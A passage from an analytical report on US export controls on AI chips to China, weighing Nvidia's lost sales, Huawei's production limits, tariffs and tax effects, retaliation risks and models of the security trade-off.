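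After the 2019 restrictions, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the 2022 controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68%, compared with 27% for the rest. The study found no case in which managers told investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

The 2022 result doesn't show that controls encourage research. The government restricted AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were those that benefited most from the AI boom. Schumacher offers this explanation, along with two others: government subsidies, and the affected companies keeping their most advanced customers. The companies might have spent even more on research without the controls. The study does show that any harm was too small to stop their research spending from growing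 very quickly.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found substantial harm to American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had put on a restricted list. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, their paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared these companies with similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry over the three years before and after the listing.

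The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Between 2010 and 2022, 156 suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value after these announcements, or about $130 billion altogether. They also stopped selling to some Chinese companies that weren't on the list, probably because they feared those customers would be listed next or would pass the goods on. In three years, they didn't find enough new customers elsewhere to replace the ones they had lost.

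The suppliers in the New York Fed study were in roughly the position of the model's vendor with spare capacity, unlike Nvidia, which has none for its newest chips. The suppliers still didn't significantly reduce their capital spending, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that their long-term opportunities were mostly intact. But capital spending doesn't include research, so the study doesn't show whether the first step of the argument holds.

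### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, has gained a lot of market share in China. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei and Nvidia each had about 40% of the country's $20.4 billion accelerator market in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. A year earlier, Huawei's share was a third of Nvidia's. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

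Smaller Chinese companies have grown too. Fortune (2025) reported that Cambricon's revenue rose about 4,300% from a very low base. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of it.

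Jensen Huang put Nvidia's remaining share in China at zero, while IDC put it at 34%. Huang may have meant only Nvidia's own new sales, whereas a count of chips arriving in China can include those that came through other companies.

A large share of the Chinese market is still a small amount of computing power. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
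| Accelerators in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Flagship chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimates. The Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the four-year-old H100, but it compares better on memory. At these prices, which include a guess at Huawei's, the two chips in the table offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for some of the work of running models.

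In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire (2025) argues that manufacturing limits will keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia. Huawei can't use TSMC, so it depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. McGuire assumed, generously, that Huawei would make 2 million accelerators in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The computing power it produces would still fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output.

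McGuire supports the controls, but his forecast has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between his middle and high scenarios. He also correctly expected, from Huawei's published plans, that its new chips would have a lower TPP than its previous best, the Ascend 910C.

Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than anything else. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, so half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators will use slower memory. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

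The limit should ease after that. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

These forecasts assume that controls on chipmaking machines and memory stay in place. If the United States and its allies relaxed those controls but kept banning finished accelerators, Chinese chipmakers would have both a protected market and the means to supply it. The later cost of a chip ban therefore depends a good deal on whether the controls on machines and memory remain.

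### Learning by making more chips

Chipmakers get better with practice. Every batch of wafers gives engineers more data about where defects come from. If defects are scattered at random, the share of dies (the individual pieces of silicon on a wafer) that have none is roughly:

Yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably because large dies fail too often on SMIC's process. If the defect rate were 0.2, a number chosen only for illustration, the yield would be 26% for the larger die and 45% for the smaller one. If SMIC then learned enough to halve the defect rate, the yield of the smaller die would rise to 67%, and Huawei would get about 50% more working dies from the same wafers.

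Restricting Nvidia's sales gives Huawei more practice only if Huawei makes more chips as a result, which it probably won't in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips this year, that this won't meet demand, and that the price has risen by about 20%. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's absence can't add much to its production.

If free competition from Nvidia had nevertheless cut Huawei's 2026 output by a tenth, Huawei's total for 2025 and 2026 would have been 2.15 million chips instead of 2.3 million. Assuming its costs fall by 20% every time its total output doubles, each chip would have cost only about 2% more to make.

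Protection probably helps Huawei more by encouraging investment. Higher prices give it more money, and a chipmaker that expects Nvidia to stay out of the market can build a factory with less worry about finding customers. SMIC plans to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach half a million by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. The closed market very likely contributed to that plan.

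Older evidence also suggests that controls speed up substitution. Crosignani and colleagues found that restricted Chinese companies took on new Chinese suppliers and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Foreign companies that already supplied them also gained revenue. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes another study, which found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

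But a company can replace its suppliers and still be harmed. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that foreign companies lost revenue, employees and assets after the United States put them on its restricted list. A Chinese company's switch from an American part to a worse Chinese one counts as a successful substitution in supplier data, even if the company's products suffer.

### Why does Beijing limit imports?

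China's government has been discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips since 2025. That July, regulators summoned Nvidia over security concerns about its H20 chip (Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025)). In September, they reportedly told China's top technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips (InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*). A day after that ban, Huawei published its plans for faster chips (Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025)). The technology companies still wanted Nvidia's products, according to TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*.

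McGuire thought that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. He reasoned that China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help. If that had been the whole explanation, Beijing should have welcomed the much more powerful H200, but it blocked most of them, leaving about 600,000 in Hong Kong. It may have been holding out for Blackwells, but that would mean going without the H200s' computing power while it negotiated.

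Beijing is more likely accepting a shortage now to become less dependent later. Washington has banned several chips it once allowed, so a Chinese company that builds its business on American chips can lose its supply without warning. China also set up a national investment fund in 2014 to build up its own chip industry, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips as a class.

Import limits make the most sense as a way to get Chinese developers to rewrite their software and to assure chipmakers that their new factories will have customers. They also help smaller chip designers, which would be the first to lose orders to Nvidia. They seem to do little for Huawei's immediate sales, because it already has more orders than it can fill.

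Beijing's policy reduces the sales lost to an American restriction. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026 would be 30% to 35% if it could sell the H200 there and 8% if it couldn't. If the market grows by 50% this year, in line with Bernstein's long-term forecast, it will be worth about $31 billion. The difference in Nvidia's share would then be worth $7 billion to $8 billion, compared with Huang's $50 billion. Even that lower range looks too optimistic next to the $2.4 billion of Hopper products that Nvidia sold there in its last quarter of shipments.

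Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributes some of those failed sales to Chinese customs disputes and to Washington's demands to control how buyers used the chips. It also reports that Chinese authorities were advising companies to buy domestic chips.

It is harder to say what Beijing would have done if Washington had never restricted chip sales. Beijing evidently tolerated large imports before the controls, when China provided about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. The American restrictions probably made its policy much stricter, which is a good reason to count some of the lost Chinese market as a cost of the 2022 controls. But lifting the controls now would not necessarily win that market back for Nvidia.

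### What would keep developers on Nvidia's software?

Nvidia launched CUDA in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general computing. The platform includes a way of writing programs for the chips, a compiler that turns those programs into machine instructions, and libraries of ready-made code for common jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers. It runs only on Nvidia's chips.

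Most AI developers use higher-level tools that call Nvidia's libraries instead of writing CUDA code themselves. To switch to another vendor, a developer has to check that every operation its model uses has an equivalent, rewrite any code that doesn't, and then find out why some of it runs slowly. This can take months, and its engineers may have spent years learning CUDA.

CUDA also improves with use. Leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find problems, which Nvidia fixes in its software or its next design. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is still years behind, according to Epoch AI. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

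This can change quickly. DeepSeek optimised its next major model, V4, for Ascend chips and CANN before releasing it in April 2026, and gave Huawei early access that Nvidia and AMD didn't get. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek now runs its own service on Ascend chips, and that Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 within hours of its release. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, so V4 doesn't prove that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia. But in DeepSeek, Huawei now has the kind of demanding customer that helped to improve CUDA.

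Selling older chips would slow this down. The H200 uses the same platform as Blackwell and Rubin, so Chinese developers who program H200s keep skills and code that they could use on newer Nvidia chips. If both governments later allowed more trade, these developers could return to Nvidia without starting again. Chinese developers also publish a lot of code, and if they write it for CUDA, Nvidia's customers elsewhere benefit.

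The benefit may be small. Developers can keep their CUDA skills with a modest number of chips, and Chinese companies already have access to many through earlier purchases, smuggling and rentals abroad. Cutting off those rentals, as the November rule partly does, may weaken CUDA's position in China more than refusing to sell H200s. The Chinese government is also pushing developers to switch regardless of what the US allows. Chinese companies that expect another cutoff will also want their software to run on Ascend chips, even if they can buy Nvidia's for now.

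The largest developers are less locked in than the argument suggests, because they can pay engineers to support several kinds of chips. Anthropic, for example, uses TPUs and Trainium chips, which don't run CUDA. Nvidia could lose part of its software advantage to its American rivals even if it kept every customer in China.

### Could Chinese chips win customers elsewhere?

So far, Huawei has few chips to export. Eric Xu, who leads the company, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei can't meet demand at home and doesn't plan a push abroad. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any large AI chip cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and ran.

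He argues that selling chips to China could create the foreign competition that people hope to prevent. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals, mainly because those rivals couldn't get enough chips. With 3 million H200s, the Chinese companies could start to build data centres in other countries and compete with Amazon and Microsoft. The sales would benefit Nvidia but might hurt its largest American customers.

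By 2030 Huawei may have more to sell abroad. Its chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but it connects up to 8,192 of them into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the performance gap for some models if Huawei's software is good enough, although Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to check. A foreign buyer with cheap electricity and a limited budget might well accept such a system.

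Such competition could cost Nvidia more than losing sales in China. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. If American restrictions lowered Nvidia's share of it by 22 to 27 percentage points, the gap in Bernstein's forecast for 2026, Nvidia would lose $15 billion to $18 billion of sales in 2030. But if Chinese competition forced Nvidia to cut prices worldwide by 5%, it would lose $21 billion of profit on its expected revenue of about $424 billion for the 2027 financial year, since its costs wouldn't fall.

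A price cut that large is hard to imagine while Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia and buyers are queuing for chips. It becomes more plausible if Chinese memory production grows as planned and the shortage ends at about the same time. Even then, the American restrictions would account for only part of the cut, because China would have built up its chip industry anyway.

### What happened to American satellites

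People who worry about the long-term cost of export controls often point to commercial satellites. In the 1990s, American satellite makers helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches, and politicians accused them of giving away missile technology. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites on the list of controlled weapons from March 1999. Every foreign sale then needed a State Department licence, as did many technical discussions with foreign customers, including those in allied countries.

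By one widely quoted count, American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008. The European company Alcatel advertised satellites without American parts, and a Chinese rocket carried one into orbit in 2007. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export rules in 2014.

The controls probably explain some of the decline, but not all of it. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies attributed about $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to the controls, or roughly $590 million a year. Operators ordered around 20 large commercial satellites a year in that period. At perhaps $150 million each, the market was worth about $3 billion a year, and the 33 percentage points of lost share were worth about $1 billion. On these rough figures, the controls explain about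 60% of the lost share. The true figure is probably lower because the survey also counted parts and other space products, but it could be higher because the survey couldn't count customers who never asked for a quote.

American satellite makers also had other problems at the time. Demand fell after the telecoms crash of 2000, and a weak euro made European satellites cheaper for a few years. With only about 20 orders a year, each order moved a company's market share by about five percentage points, so the measured change in share depends heavily on the starting year.

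A similar decline is less likely in the accelerator market for now. European companies could already build satellites about as good as the American ones, and they had room for more orders. Most of the good alternatives to Nvidia's accelerators, by contrast, are also American, and TSMC makes nearly all of them under the same export rules. The satellite controls also applied to customers in every country, while most of the chip restrictions have been aimed at China. The November rule is a little closer to the satellite controls, because it makes buyers in Malaysia and Brazil wait for licences too.

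## How do governments weigh lost revenue against security?

A government that restricts chip sales may lose tax revenue, provoke retaliation and upset its allies. In return, it hopes to slow a rival's progress in AI, a benefit that is much harder to measure than any of these drawbacks.

### What does the treasury lose?

In a 2025 interview, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the H20 ban had cost the company $15 billion in sales and the US government about $3 billion in taxes. His tax figure is consistent with the federal rate of 21%, which comes to $3.15 billion on $15 billion of profit. Companies pay tax on profit, not revenue, but Nvidia had already made the chips or ordered their parts, so the lost sales reduced its profit by the full $15 billion, as calculated earlier.

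The true figure was probably smaller. In the first half of its 2026 financial year, Nvidia paid 14.9% of its pre-tax income in tax, which would make the loss about $2.2 billion. The rate was low partly because of a deduction for income from foreign customers, which sales to China would probably have qualified for.

A sold-out vendor still makes most of its profit after a ban, so the treasury can still tax that profit. The next table uses the three cases from the earlier model and assumes a tax of 14% on export profit, roughly the rate the deduction allows, and 21% on everything else, including the gains of domestic chip buyers.

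| Case | Change in vendor's tax | Change in home buyers' tax | Effect on the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | −$3.5 billion | None | −$3.5 billion |
| Sold out, clearing price | −$0.9 billion | +$2.1 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| Sold out, price held at $35,000 | +$1.1 billion | +$1.0 billion | +$2.1 billion |

In the second case, the treasury gains because profit moves from exports to domestic sales, which are taxed more heavily, although the country as a whole loses a little. If both were taxed at 21%, the treasury would lose about $0.2 billion instead. The buyers' tax would also arrive late, since companies can deduct the cost of new chips before the chips have earned much.

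Nvidia's tax bill has grown despite the restrictions, from $7.9 billion in the first half of the 2026 financial year to $23.4 billion in the first half of the 2027 financial year. Between the same two periods, revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong fell from $13.6 billion to $12.4 billion.

### The 15% share and the 25% tariff

The US government has also tried to collect money directly from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in exchange for export licences. Donald Trump had first asked for 20%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How the world’s most valuable company got caught in the middle* (2025). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials called the payments voluntary.

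The arrangement can't have raised much. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government expected 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under those licences, so 15% would have been about $9 million.

Trump first asked for half of the revenue from the more powerful H200, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. Huang described the negotiation to Congress in December 2026, according to Minval Politika. Besides the constitutional ban on export taxes, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 prohibits fees for licence applications, as Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* explains. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, objected to the original proposal.

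The administration then turned the charge into the import tariff it collects on H200s when they stop in the United States for testing. Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026 under a national-security provision of a 1962 trade law. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* points out that it works as an export levy, because it exempts chips imported to build up the American technology industry.

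For months the tariff raised very little. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October. If it paid the 25% tariff on all of them, the government collected $600 million.

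Tariff receipts could be about $4 billion higher if the 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong, at $27,000 each, also passed through the United States. But it isn't clear how they reached Hong Kong.

The government had hoped for more revenue. From December 2025 to May 2026, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). If all of them had shipped at $27,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $6 billion, or roughly 0.1% of a year's federal revenue.

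### Enforcement, retaliation and allies

Enforcement costs the government little, since the entire budget of BIS is a few hundred million dollars a year. Companies bear most of the cost because they have to test chips, keep records of who uses them, and increasingly track where they are. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

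Spending little on enforcement also makes a restriction less effective. Teter told Congress that he wasn't aware of Nvidia checking on any H200 after it was shipped to China, according to a statement quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Khaleej Times cites a report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist.

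Retaliation could cost much more. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. China's commerce ministry also promised countermeasures to the November 2026 rule but didn't say what they would be, according to The Vanguard USA.

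American industry has reason to worry about such controls. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) traces rare-earth magnets from the Chinese city of Chengdu to the radars of F-35 fighter jets and the seats of Tesla cars. A shortage of a cheap magnet can stop production of an expensive product, so the damage can be many times the value of the lost trade. If a chip restriction had a one-in-ten chance of provoking a measure that would cost the United States $50 billion, the expected cost would be $5 billion. That is more than the $2 billion national loss in the earlier model of a $50 billion market where a sold-out vendor charges the clearing price.

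Like Nvidia's losses, allies' losses depend on whether their companies can find other buyers. TSMC in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea are short of capacity, so a ban on accelerator sales to China probably costs them little in 2026. The Dutch company ASML is more exposed because it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), and Congress is considering further limits on chipmaking machines. Malaysia is also exposed because some of its data centres borrowed heavily to serve Chinese tenants. In the November rule, Washington also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

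These losses are not part of the American national loss, but they matter to the United States because it needs its allies' help. Alekseev and Lin estimate that when each country acts alone, China's export policy shifts the military balance by 2.1% and the American policy shifts it by 1.7%. When American allies join in, the American policy has three times the effect of China's. Smuggling cuts the effect by more than half.

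### From chips to months

Supporters of the restrictions want to delay when China gets AI systems useful for weapons, cyberattacks or intelligence gathering. An estimate of that delay can start from how many chips each side has and how fast the computing needed for a leading model is growing.

Suppose one country has 7.2 times as much computing power as another, and both increase what they use for training fivefold every year. The second country reaches the first one's current level when its own computing has grown 7.2 times. In general:

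Delay in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here that is ln 7.2 ÷ ln 5, or 1.97 ÷ 1.61, which is about 1.2 years. The ratio of 7.2 is close to the real one, since Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and 10% in China. The 5 is there because training computing has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, progress is equivalent to fifteenfold annual growth in computing power, and the delay is shorter. The second row of this table shows a hypothetical case in which looser rules had moved a tenth of the world's computing power from the United States to China.

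| American and Chinese shares | Ratio | Delay with fivefold growth | Delay with fifteenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% and 10% | 7.2 | 14.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 62% and 20% | 3.1 | 8.4 months | 5.0 months |

By this method, the restrictions would delay China by about four to six months. The method assumes that both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest training run. China could shorten the delay by concentrating its chips in one company, or by learning from models American companies have published. American companies also split their computing among several competing developers, which makes the effective ratio smaller than 7.2.

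Besides delaying training, restricting chip sales limits how many copies of a model a country can run. Once both countries have equally good models, the one with a seventh of the other's computing power can run only about a seventh as many copies. That matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents searching for software flaws at once. It also matters if AI systems do much of the research on their successors, since the country that can run more of them might then pull further ahead.

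Nobody has turned these estimates into an agreed sum of money. An analyst would have to guess how much getting a model later would weaken China's military, how likely a conflict is, and how much harm the extra capability would do in that conflict. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of five, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125. Some of the evidence is also secret. A lead of a few months may be worth a great deal if the leader can use it to stay ahead, or almost nothing if both countries end up equally capable.

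### A model of the trade-off

Alekseev and Lin, economists at Harvard, infer the value of security from what governments already spend on it. Their model covers dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses.

In each country, households and a defence department buy goods. Each government cares about its households' consumption and its military's strength relative to the other country's. Taxing exports of a chip benefits the home country by making the foreign military pay more for it. But the tax also raises the price of electronics that foreign factories make with the chip and home consumers import.

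Two measures describe these effects:

- **Military centrality** is the share of a good's export sales that ends up with the foreign military, counting what the military buys inside other products.
- **Distortion centrality** is the share that comes back to the home country inside imported products.

Alekseev and Lin estimate that, of each dollar of American chips sold to China, very roughly 20 cents goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents to electronics that return to the United States. Both figures include an adjustment for taxes along the way.

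With two countries, and leaving out China's own import tariffs, their condition for the best export tax *t* comes to:

t ÷ (1 + t) = (T + s × military centrality − distortion centrality) ÷ σ

In the simplest version of the model, the weight on security, *s*, is the home military budget divided by the foreign one. This is because a government that has chosen its defence budget well gains as much from making the foreign military's purchases 1% more expensive as it does from 1% of its own budget. The parameter σ measures how easily foreign buyers switch to another supplier. *T* is what the country gains by making foreigners pay more, as a monopolist would. Nvidia already charges far more than its costs, so it makes sense to set *T* to zero for accelerators.

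Suppose the American military budget is three times China's and σ is 2.5, close to the figure that Alekseev and Lin use for imports. Then *t* ÷ (1 + *t*) is (3 × 0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 2.5, or 0.2, and the best tax is 25%. This matches the H200 tariff by coincidence, and modest changes to the assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumptions | Military centrality | Distortion centrality | σ | Best export tax |
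|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in general | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 25% |
| No chips return in imports | 0.20 | 0 | 2.5 | 32% |
| Little military use | 0.05 | 0 | 2.5 | 6% |
| Heavy military use | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 | 150% |
| Easy to replace | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8 | 7% |

Accelerators probably have a lower distortion centrality than chips in general, because most of them stay in data centres instead of going into phones or laptops that China exports. Their military centrality is much harder to judge. A company might train a model on 50,000 civilian chips and then sell the model to the army for almost nothing. Purchase records would show hardly any military use, even if the model were very valuable to the army. Alekseev and Lin note that Nvidia's AI chips may be a bottleneck for innovation but not for weapons production.

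The last row of the table is relevant to Huawei's progress, because an American tax or ban can achieve less as Huawei's chips improve. If a government can choose only between free trade and a ban, then in the model a ban is better when the best tax would be high enough.

In the model, trade policy also has a limited effect on the military balance. If the Chinese government can raise taxes on its households to pay for more expensive military goods, the effect of the best American export taxes on that balance shrinks from 1.7% to 0.3%. Support for a country's own defence industry has about five times the effect of trade policy, because militaries buy mostly from domestic producers.

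### Does charging for licences put a price on security?

Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the H200 arrangement shows the administration "has put our national security up for sale". A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to China's military, and the government has no security reason to charge for a chip that is harmless.

In Alekseev and Lin's model, when each chip does a small amount of harm, a tax can reduce the number sold and make the foreign buyer pay for some of the damage, much as a pollution tax does. A ban would give up sales that are worth more than the harm they cause. But the tax has to be set according to the harm, and Trump and Huang negotiated the 25% rate instead. A tax also does little good if the danger comes from a few buyers who are willing to pay 25% more.

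The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If Nvidia bears the whole tariff on an H200 sold for $27,000, the government collects $6,750 from the tariff and, at Nvidia's recent tax rate of 16.5%, about $2,200 from its remaining profit. By the earlier calculation, the H200's memory would otherwise have gone into three-quarters of a newer B200. At the average Blackwell price and Nvidia's usual margin, the tax on the profit from that share of a B200 would be about $4,300. The government collects about twice as much by approving the Chinese sale, although Nvidia earns only about half as much before income tax.

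Meeks also points to Nvidia's $25 million donation towards a White House ballroom, made about a month before the approval. Huang told Congress that the two were unrelated, and Meeks has offered no evidence that the donation was a condition of the approval. Nothing in the public record proves that money decided the outcome. But Fortune reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has presented the 15% arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China. If the practice spreads, other countries may doubt that American controls are about security and be less willing to join them.

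### A break-even test

A restriction is worth having if:

Yearly security benefit > national loss + long-run costs + diplomatic costs

The national loss, as before, counts only losses to the vendor and home buyers. Long-run costs include any help the restriction gives to foreign competitors, and diplomatic costs include retaliation. Lost tax isn't added separately because the vendor's pre-tax profit already includes it. Lost tariff revenue is added only if foreign buyers would have paid the tariff through higher prices. If Nvidia would have paid it, the tariff would only have transferred money from an American company to the US government.

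Opponents of a restriction often compare its benefit with lost sales, which biases the test against it. Suppose restricting the $50 billion Chinese market is worth $10 billion a year in security and has no long-run or diplomatic costs. That benefit is far smaller than the $50 billion in lost sales. But if the vendor is sold out and charges the clearing price, the country loses only about $2 billion, so the restriction is well worth it. If the vendor has spare capacity, the country loses $36 billion and the restriction is not worth it.

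Alekseev and Lin assume that the last dollar of military spending is worth as much to Americans as a dollar left with households. From this they calculate that the United States values winning a potential conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP, or about $51 trillion at the 2018 level. The estimate falls to 36% of GDP, or about $7.4 trillion, if they leave out existing stocks of weapons and the forces of allies. Dividing a restriction's cost by either estimate gives the smallest increase in the chance of winning that would justify the restriction.

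| Cost used in the test | Increase needed if winning is worth $51 trillion | Increase needed if winning is worth $7.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| National loss when sold out at the clearing price ($2 billion) | 0.004 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |
| National loss with spare capacity ($36 billion) | 0.07 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Lost sales ($50 billion) | 0.1 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |

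Nobody can measure changes this small, so the test can't settle whether to sell H200s. It also assumes that the United States already spends the right amount on its military. If the country spends too much, the test's estimate of the value of winning is too high, and some restrictions will pass the test when they should fail.

The test should count only the costs and benefits that the restriction causes. If Beijing turns away most H200s anyway, an American ban on them denies China few chips and costs Nvidia few sales. If smugglers or foreign data centres replace half of the denied computing power, the restriction delivers roughly half the benefit, but the national loss may hardly fall.

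### What does the law require?

The Export Control Reform Act directs the government to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary for national security or foreign policy. It also calls for the government to keep evaluating how controls affect American leadership in technology. When BIS reviews a licence application, it must consider the effect on the American defence industry.

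However, the act doesn't require BIS to publish this weighing or put a dollar value on either side. It also exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures and from most court review, so a company would struggle to overturn a restriction by arguing that BIS had underestimated its cost.

The forecast in the January 2026 rule counts 100 more licence applications a year, which measures paperwork rather than changes in sales. BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment and submit their own estimates of its cost, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The best-known forecasts of the November rule's cost to Nvidia come from banks.

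The November rule also had unusual authors. Katten reported that, according to BIS, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department, which collects taxes, had directed and written it.

BIS relies partly on exporters for information about the market. In early 2026 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese customers what changes they wanted, and Teter then explained the customers' position to American officials on a call, according to a congressional summary of his testimony reported by Khaleej Times. The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants, and that the final conditions protected national security. It isn't clear whether the department accepted any of the Chinese companies' changes.

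### Two bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required vendors to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China or certain other countries, and would have barred vendors from giving foreign buyers better prices. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes this as a right of first refusal. If no American company wanted the chips, the vendor could still have exported them.

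The effect of such a right depends on how the vendor sets its price. In the earlier model, a sold-out vendor charging $35,000 leaves home buyers 1.6 million chips short, so they would claim all 600,000 meant for export. The right would then work as a ban that costs the vendor nothing. At the clearing price of $45,000, home buyers already have every chip they want, so exports would continue. The vendor could therefore avoid much of the rule's effect by raising its price at home.

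The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Nvidia and the White House had opposed it. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it.

As introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, much as the government does for large arms sales. Congress could then have blocked a licence by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

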